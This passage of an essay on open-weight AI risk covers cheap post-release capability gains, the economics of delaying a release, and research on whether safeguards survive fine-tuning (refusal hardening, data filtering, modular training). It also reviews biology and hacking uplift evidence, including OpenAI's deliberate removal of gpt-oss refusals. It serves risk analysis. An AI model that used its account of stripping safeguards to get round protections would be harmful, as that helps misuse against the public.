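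Cursor then trained a second model, Composer 2.5, from the same weights. It scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, level with the newer Claude Opus 4.7, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that it also came third on an independent index of coding agents. Testing Kimi K2.5 in January would have given a poor idea of what models trained from its weights could do by the summer.

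Few people could repeat what Cursor did in building Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), so Cursor paid for the rest. A terrorist cell could not do that much training, and a government that could might not need Kimi's weights. The improvement was also in programming, the skill Cursor trained for, although programming is close to hacking.

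Some improvements take much less computation. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. When the model began to end its reasoning too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 8 correct answers (26.7%) to 17 (56.7%). The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time, a four-hundredth of the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft treaty.

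The reasoning in those 1,000 examples came from a stronger closed model, so as frontier models advance, outsiders get better material for improving weights that are already public.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates, for a range of such techniques, how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. In one case, researchers taught a small model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, and it beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and have little confidence in any single figure. Most of the techniques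 also help with only some tasks.

One proposal is a "safety buffer", which would apply protections at a lower level of ability than the one thought to be hazardous. For open weights, this would be an alternative to refusing every near-frontier release, because a developer could publish a model that would still be harmless after a large improvement. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would similarly set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be, because nobody knows how much a model improves when people combine several techniques.

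### What it is worth to wait

A choice that can wait until more is known has what economists call option value. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its new model would lead to a $1 trillion catastrophe, the top of Greenblatt's range for a year's damage from AI-assisted pandemics. Suppose also that open weights would bring $10 billion more in benefits than hosted access in the first year, and $20 billion more in all the years after that.

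If the developer publishes now, it can expect $30 billion in benefits and $20 billion in harm, a net gain of $10 billion. If it waits a year and learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, it gives up the first year's $10 billion in benefits but never publishes a dangerous model. It then has a 98% chance of gaining the remaining $20 billion, which is worth $19.6 billion. Waiting is therefore the best of the three options, and publishing now is better than never publishing.

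The table shows the expected gain, in billions of dollars, for other levels of risk. Its last column assumes that a year of waiting reveals only half of dangerous models and that the developer publishes any model not found to be dangerous. Never publishing would give an expected gain of zero at every level of risk.

| Chance the model is dangerous | Publish now | Wait and learn for certain | Wait and catch half |
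|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25.0 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| 1% | 20.0 | 19.8 | 14.9 |
| 2% | 10.0 | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| 5% | −20.0 | 19.0 | −5.5 |

Publishing now is better than waiting a year when *b* > *p* × *d* × (*H* − *L*), where *b* is the first year's benefit, *p* the chance that the model is dangerous, *d* the chance that a year's wait would reveal the danger, *H* the harm and *L* the later benefits. If a year's wait is certain to reveal the danger (*d* = 1), then with the figures above, publishing now is better when *p* is below about 1%. If *p* is 2%, the first year's benefit must exceed $19.6 billion for publishing now to be better.

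The last column is the most relevant to firm opponents, who doubt that tests can show a model to be safe. If tests are that weak, developers learn less by waiting and have less reason to wait. At a 2% risk, waiting for a test that catches half of dangerous models is slightly worse than publishing at once. At 5%, the developer should not publish even a model that passes, because there is still a 2.6% chance that it is dangerous, and the expected harm of about $26 billion exceeds the $20 billion in benefits. This is the firm opponents' position, but it depends on the initial risk being high. Irreversibility alone justifies a delay when the developer would learn something from it. Justifying a refusal that no test result could change also requires an estimate of the danger, and nobody has a reliable one.

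Developers can learn a lot while they delay a release, for instance by hosting the model and watching how people try to misuse it. Zhipu AI did something like this with GLM-5.3. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu co-wrote under its other name, Z.AI, vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A delay protects people only if the developer will keep the weights private when the results are bad.

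Withholding is also less reversible than the argument suggests, because researchers and patients cannot recover the time they lose. A law is harder to undo than one company's decision. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

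### Old models and leaked models

One reply is that permanence matters little because newer models soon overtake a published one. danielms argues that open models are already far behind the models that leading laboratories use internally, and that the gap is probably widening. This reply is reasonable for hacking, because defenders with newer models can find and fix the flaws an old model would exploit, at least in software that people keep up to date.

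The argument that a released model's risks fade as newer models and defences arrive is much weaker for biology. If a model can guide a novice through making a virus, it keeps that ability however good its successors become, and nobody can patch the human body as they would a web server. An attacker might switch to a better open model, but that would hardly make anyone safer. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a post criticising forecasts that ignore open models, similarly argues that risks from open models are generally much harder to mitigate, even when the models lag behind.

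Another reply is that closed weights can also be leaked or stolen. Besides the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model, MIRI mentioned a leak at the French company Mistral, where someone anonymously posted a link to a model's weights on the message board 4chan. Bengio and colleagues add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

The possibility of a leak makes withholding less valuable, but only a high chance of one would change the decision. In the example with a 2% risk and certain knowledge after a year, a 10% chance of a leak during that year would lower the value of waiting from $19.6 billion to $17.6 billion. Publishing now would be as good as waiting only if the chance of a leak were almost 50%. These figures also assume that every leak would do as much harm as publication, although a foreign intelligence service that stole a model would probably keep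 it secret. Improving security is a better response to the danger of leaks than publishing.

### Waiting for a first disaster

Scott Alexander accepts that open weights could do serious harm and doubts they can last, but he would not fight them now. In his August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters and readily overreacts once they begin, citing the September 11 attacks, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in. He would therefore work on prevention only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike.

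Alexander does not think it is true of hacking. He expects criminals to use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and governments to then panic and ban the models. He expects bioterrorism to follow a similar course. The median death toll on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one. He expects a ban as soon as that happens.

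In the meantime, he thinks, a campaign against open weights would use up all of the AI safety movement's goodwill "and still fail". In July 2026, officials dropped their plans against Chinese models after the industry protested, which supports that prediction. He wants people who worry about AI to say honestly what they expect and save their influence for urgent causes. He would be shocked if defenders with open models prevented even a small disaster, but he thinks the benefits of open weights are large enough to justify giving them the chance.

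Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument to his own argument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The likelihood of this depends on how often attempts happen. As a rough calculation, if six months separate the two points and attempts happen at random, once a year on average, there is a 61% chance of no attempt in between. With four attempts a year, the chance falls to 14%. An attempt would also serve as a warning only if investigators learned that AI had helped, and with an open model no company has records of what the attacker asked.

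He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. The first claim is plausible, though nobody knows how many potential attackers there are. The second is less certain, since the Hugging Face break-in did not lead to restrictions on open weights. But that break-in is limited evidence because the attacking models were OpenAI's own, and a damaging attack using an open model might have a very different effect.

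A more serious objection is that a ban could stop the next release but would not retrieve the model used in the attack or any other model published by then. If the ban came quickly, those models might be only slightly more dangerous than the one that caused the first deaths. But people could go on improving them in private, with new tools and with training runs as small as the one in *s1*. Alexander's plan is therefore safe only if such improvements cannot turn a model that helps a bioterrorist a little into one that helps a great deal, and nobody has shown whether they can.

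Waiting for proof of harm is also risky for supporters of open weights. Özcan and colleagues, who want most models to stay open, warn that "one misuse could end openness altogether". A government acting in a panic would be less likely to spare harmless models than one that had already set a narrow rule.

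## Whether safeguards can survive release

A government could write a narrow rule more easily if developers knew how to make a capable model permanently safe. Esvelt and his co-authors think nobody can do this for a model that could guide someone through causing a pandemic. Researchers have tried four main approaches: teaching the model to refuse, hardening it against tampering, keeping dangerous material out of its training data, and confining risky knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can delete before release.

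Most tests of these safeguards measure how much fine-tuning they withstand, often counted in steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training software adjusts the weights slightly. More steps take an attacker more computation. But step counts from different studies are hard to compare, because steps vary in size and researchers use different definitions of when a model has recovered a lost ability.

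### Refusals and hardened refusals

Developers train a finished model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them. This training teaches the model to withhold knowledge but does not remove that knowledge from the model.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how well refusals withstand tampering in 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, tuned every attack over 40 trials, and scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test, because some heavily altered models agreed to everything but may have become too weak to give dangerous help. Within that limit, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74.

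Five of the 21 models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. Some hardening methods simulate tampering during training so that the model learns to keep refusing harmful requests despite it. Others disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Related methods, called unlearning, are meant to erase harmful knowledge from a trained model.

Researchers who design such defences often report that they hold for thousands of training examples or more. Casper and colleagues report that when outsiders test them, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Methods that do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives an even lower estimate of dozens of examples and a matter of minutes. *Shaping capabilities with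 token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps. The opponents' claim is well supported for safeguards that a developer adds after the main training.

### The Deep Ignorance study

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to stop a model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text.

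The filter worked in two stages. The team first used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of them to be flagged and were kept. The team then used a small, specially trained model to classify the flagged documents and removed those rated risky. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, 8% to 9% of the total, including much harmless biology. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

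O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that covers fairly harmless facts related to real weapons rather than knowledge of the weapons themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall.

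The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on scientific text about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this text as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge. The same harmless fine-tuning quickly undid "circuit breaking", a leading hardening method, which suggests that an ordinary user could remove that safeguard by accident.

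The main weakness was that filtered models could still use information they were given. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. Esvelt had warned of both methods, and in this test supplying text worked far better than fine-tuning.

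O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone able to search for the right information could use it without a model's help, so the model adds little. That is reasonable for single facts, but less convincing when a strong model could read dozens of papers and explain to a novice how they fit together, which a model of this size could not do.

The team also found that adding false information about biological threats to the training data worked no better than filtering alone. Filtering does not reliably prevent general tendencies, they found, such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests. They suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that a model can learn from anywhere in the data.

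O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. They admit that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

### Later tests of filtering

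*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the study's main result. Models with different weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds when trained further. Rosati and colleagues converted the weights of the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models into equivalent sets, using almost no compute, and fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps. The table shows the percentage of questions each model then answered correctly.

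| Model | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, converted | 69.3 | 54.0 |

They also used the same method to make the unfiltered model learn less readily than the original filtered one. They conclude that filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance, which goes somewhat beyond their figures. On the held-back questions, which better show what a model has learned, the conversion closed about three-fifths of the gap. Three runs per model, with a spread of about five points, are too few to tell whether the remaining difference is real. The filtered models' advantage is probably smaller than it looked in 2025, but it may not be zero.

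Filtering may also work better when combined with other methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data, then every 50 steps used some of the removed documents to train the model to be worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text, in millions of tokens, each model needed during fine-tuning to predict such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. They compared their method with filtering whole documents, filtering individual medical words, and applying unlearning to the filtered model after training.

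| Parameters | Document filtering | Word filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, DETER required about 20 times as much text as document filtering alone. It barely affected general performance but made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test models above about a billion parameters or any hazardous subject.

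Every model eventually caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's original training text. The models with filtering alone caught up after about 100,000 tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million. Much of that difference probably comes from what each study measured, since a model can learn to predict medical prose without learning the facts needed to answer specialised questions.

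### Modular training

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wanted to offer advanced virology only to a vetted laboratory would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

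One method adds a small extra module to each layer of the model for every risky subject, such as virology. General text trains the general weights. Virology text always trains the virology modules but trains the general weights only part of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the modules. During some of the general training, a randomly chosen module is also switched on, so the model learns to work with or without it. A developer could then host the full model for approved users, delete the risky modules from a copy, and publish that copy's weights.

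In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. They measured its performance by how far through training an ordinary model would have been when it performed equally well. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an earlier study of confining knowledge in this way, used a similar measure. By their measure, deleting the modules removed the risky subjects about as thoroughly as filtering, and performance on general text stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. The method needed one training run, whereas filtering would have needed five.

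The modular method did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the data. On the risky subjects, the filtered model performed as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, and the modular model as well as one 60% of the way through. Roland and colleagues think this is because unlabelled virology text mostly trains the module that already specialises in virology. This could be a large practical advantage, because no developer can label the whole internet correctly.

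The evidence on tampering is more limited. Roland and colleagues tried to restore each deleted subject with about half a million tokens, about 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. The modular model resisted tampering about as well as a filtered one, while fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method. The researchers describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect that more data or computation would partly restore the knowledge, even in a filtered model.

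Roland and colleagues also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the larger ones fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the deleted subjects. But they caution that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. Absolute ability matters more for pandemic risk, because that risk depends on how much a model can help someone make a virus, however far it trails an ordinary model.

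Anthropic has not used the method in its own products, and nobody knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei cited the work as a possible way to make open models safer, but said guardrails are very difficult to apply to them.

### A barrier that gets cheaper to cross

A safeguard in published weights also weakens over time, as attackers get cheaper chips, better training methods and AI agents that can do the engineering for them. Nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than it costs to train an equivalent model from scratch, and that cost is falling too.

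Suppose that removing a safeguard costs $10,000 in computing today. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, the price will fall to about $3,600 in three years. If better methods also cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues of MIRI assume for training, the price will fall to about $135. At that faster rate, a safeguard would have to cost about $740,000 to remove now for its removal to cost $10,000 in three years. The faster rate may be too pessimistic, because advances in training a model from scratch may not help as much with fine-tuning.

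A safeguard that became much harder to remove as models grew could offset this decline, and the DETER results give some hope of that. The largest model tested was about nine times the size of the smallest, and undoing its safeguard took about 49 times as much computation. If that trend held for a model of a trillion parameters, a thousand times larger than any Glarou and Jaggi tested, undoing the safeguard would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. One H100 chip at full speed could do that in about a month, for roughly $2,000. In practice the job would need many chips and run less efficiently, so the price might be several times higher, but it would still be small compared with the cost of setting up a laboratory.

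Only one person has to pay to remove a model's safeguards, because that person can publish the result. But removal also takes suitable data and people who understand it, and the cost of finding them may fall more slowly than the cost of computing. A safeguard that lasts two years would also give governments time to improve DNA screening or stockpile vaccines. That delay is a good reason for a developer who will publish anyway to add a safeguard, but a weak reason to publish a model that would be dangerous without one.

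### The open problems

Casper and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in March 2026, list 16 technical problems that researchers have yet to solve.

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which kinds of harm filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and huge datasets; how dangerous abilities arise from harmless data |
| Training methods | How to make unlearning last; how to give a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
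| Testing | How to standardise tests; which changes to a model reveal the worst case; how to find the attacks and defences that matter most; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Whether users could reconstruct the part of a model that a developer keeps back; how to make such split models fast and cheap enough; whether locking models to certain chips or encrypting them is practical |
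| Tracing | How to make watermarks survive changes to a model; how to work out which models descend from which; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

Developers may not be using even the partial solutions that exist. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in a sentence or two. Only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss described tests against deliberate tampering, and none mentioned training a model to resist it. Developers may have taken measures they did not report. Filtering training data can also fail, as one attempt did with gpt-oss.

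### Not yet possible, or impossible

Anyone who has a model's weights can go on training them, so any safeguard can in principle be removed with enough work. Casper and colleagues accept this, and say developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. But no proof rules out making it too onerous for the people who would misuse a model.

The theoretical results so far are narrower. Rosati and colleagues constructed a simple mathematical example of a model that contains no information about a task but still learns it in one step. A developer therefore cannot guarantee that a model will resist tampering just by showing that it lacks the dangerous knowledge, and would also have to show something about how the model learns. The example does not show that every model that lacks information about a task learns it quickly.

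*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes fundamental limits that may rule out some other approaches, and recommends work on cryptography and model design. Existing systems for running an encrypted model can handle only tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in Kimi K3. Users would also depend on the developer to encrypt each request, so releasing an encrypted model would not be open release in the usual sense.

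The evidence therefore supports the view that making safeguards survive release is not yet possible. Esvelt wrote in May 2025 that he saw no foreseeable solution. *Deep Ignorance* appeared three months later, and researchers have since found at least two ways to build on filtering. None of these methods has been shown to stop a determined attacker. Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a model that large might infer the missing knowledge from related subjects.

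The prospects for removing dangerous knowledge also differ by subject. Virology makes up a small share of most training data, and a model can do most useful work without it. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and network defense, so removing it could ruin a model for many of its users. Casper and colleagues treat its removal as an open question. The ability to do AI research, which worries MIRI most, would probably be even harder to separate from general skill in mathematics and code. Better filtering or modular training might therefore one day satisfy the biosecurity experts without giving MIRI much reason to change its position.

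## How much danger open models have added so far

Once an open model's built-in safeguards are gone, the danger depends on what the model can do and whether people manage to use it for harm. So far, the evidence of what open models can do is much stronger than the evidence that people have used them for harm. By 2026 the best open models answered laboratory questions better than the typical expert who took the same test, and one open model had taken over a small simulated company network without help. But in the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI models were no more likely to finish the work than novices without them, and the best-documented AI-run cyberattacks used closed models.

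### Trials of people with and without a model

The most direct way to measure uplift, or how much AI improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, is a controlled trial. Researchers give some people a model and the internet, give others only the internet, and compare how well they do. For safety, many trials use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with a model, against the internet alone |
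|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 students | An hour of research on creating a biological threat | No significant gain |
| RAND, January 2024 | 15 small teams | Planning an attack over seven weeks | No significant gain |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |

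The 2024 trials tested much weaker models than those available now. Esvelt also points out that the model in OpenAI's trial may have made a difference too small to detect with that many people. By 2025 the results of desk-based trials had begun to change. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, lists one in which people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it.

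*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain on desk-based tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. Models alone often did better than novices using them.

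One of the trial's findings counts against opponents of open release. The main models were closed, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The participants did not state any intent to cause harm, but a careful attacker would not state one either.

Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants were given objectives and had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. About half could use the leading closed models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off. An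 industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial, but the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

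Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, which weakened the trial. If models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with these completion rates would miss the effect nearly two-thirds of the time. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a doubling.

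This trial is the best evidence against the fear that a chatbot can give a novice a virologist's skills. It gives less support to the view that hands-on skill is a firm barrier, because five people completed the core tasks using only the internet. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. An attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as setting up a laboratory, getting the materials and combining the separate steps into one project.

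The trial is also a better guide to the open models of early 2026 than to today's. The closed models it used date from mid-2025, though with the filters off they behaved more like open ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which is newer than any model Hong's participants used.

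Neither of the 2026 trials tested trained biologists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience benefited more, but nobody in their trial had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. The desk-based results suggest that someone who can already do the laboratory work but needs help with planning might gain much more from a model.

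### What biology benchmarks measure

Benchmarks cost less than trials, so researchers can run them on each new model. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports the original 2025 results of the Virology Capabilities Test. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions matched to their fields. GPT-5.5 later beat every expert on the test.

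Open models now do about as well as closed ones in at least one area of biology. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, tested 13 of them, including its own, on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a set of 200 questions about routine laboratory methods. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a score of 33% is better than the median expert's. All 13 models scored higher, from 43.2% to 59.3%. The table compares some of them with SecureBio's result for GPT-5.5 on the same test.

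| Model or group | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | open | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | open | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5, tested April 2026 | closed | 56.2% |
| Beam | open | 48.5% |
| Lowest of the 13 open models | open | 43.2% |
| Expert reference | | 33.0% |

Different organisations ran these tests, so a three-point gap between models means little. Kimi K3 came out only three months after SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and shows no visible lag behind it. This supports the opponents' claim that keeping the best models closed protects dangerous knowledge only briefly, though the questions cover ordinary molecular biology rather than pathogens.

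A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that a particular person could use it. The test is demanding, since a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones, but the question already contains the relevant details in technical language. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details matter or notice when the answer is wrong. That would explain why models that beat most experts on the test gave Hong's participants so little help. Uplift could therefore grow without any gain in the models' knowledge, if people became better at using them or if AI agents took over more of the work.

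### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars for computing, but who can't train such a model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without noticeably reducing its general ability. They then trained it on biology problems while it used a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

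OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the others. On four more tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. It scored 3 to 5 points higher on those tests than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model already available, when both could browse the web. The altered model was much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

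OpenAI also examined how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. They had not given the rival models the same harmful training, which would probably have raised those models' scores and made the difference smaller. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold in biology or hacking.

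OpenAI's study is strong evidence against the claim that gpt-oss itself was dangerous to release, because few attackers could match the company's training methods. Better data or more elaborate tools might have produced a somewhat higher result. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, although outside groups commented on the study.

OpenAI's finding is much weaker evidence about later models. In July 2025, a few weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open models followed three to eight months behind, they would have reached the same level between October 2025 and March 2026. The benchmark scores suggest that open models now have at least the knowledge, so the developer of a 2026 model could not rely on OpenAI's finding and would have to repeat the experiment.

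### Hacking with the open models of 2026

In August 2025 there was still a wide gap between a model's ability to answer questions about hacking and its ability to do it, though this gap should be smaller than in work that requires a laboratory. OpenAI's extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, and every version scored zero on five simulated networks unless it received hints. The model mismanaged its time, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

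Less than a year later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that an open model could complete a long attack unaided. The two government institutes used AISI's simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The two strongest closed models completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts.

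UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, since it was built with a route to the target, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Kimi K3 did worse at a more specialised skill, turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The institutes gave it 41 flaws, and it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one set of tests, but that Kimi K3 had no verified solutions on a harder set. In mid-2026,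 then, the most dangerous hacking skills were still confined to closed models.

The open models' safeguards did little to limit what the models would do, even before anyone tampered with them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack but gave no purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends, and it refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

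Open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. However, DeepSeek's model was considerably weaker, and repeated attempts on a real network would give defenders more chances to notice.

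The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This is true of fine-tuning but less true of running the models, since other companies rent out access to them. Those companies could choose to monitor for abuse. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring would need access to suitable hardware, which would exclude many individuals but few criminal organisations.

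### When open models will match the closed models of April 2026

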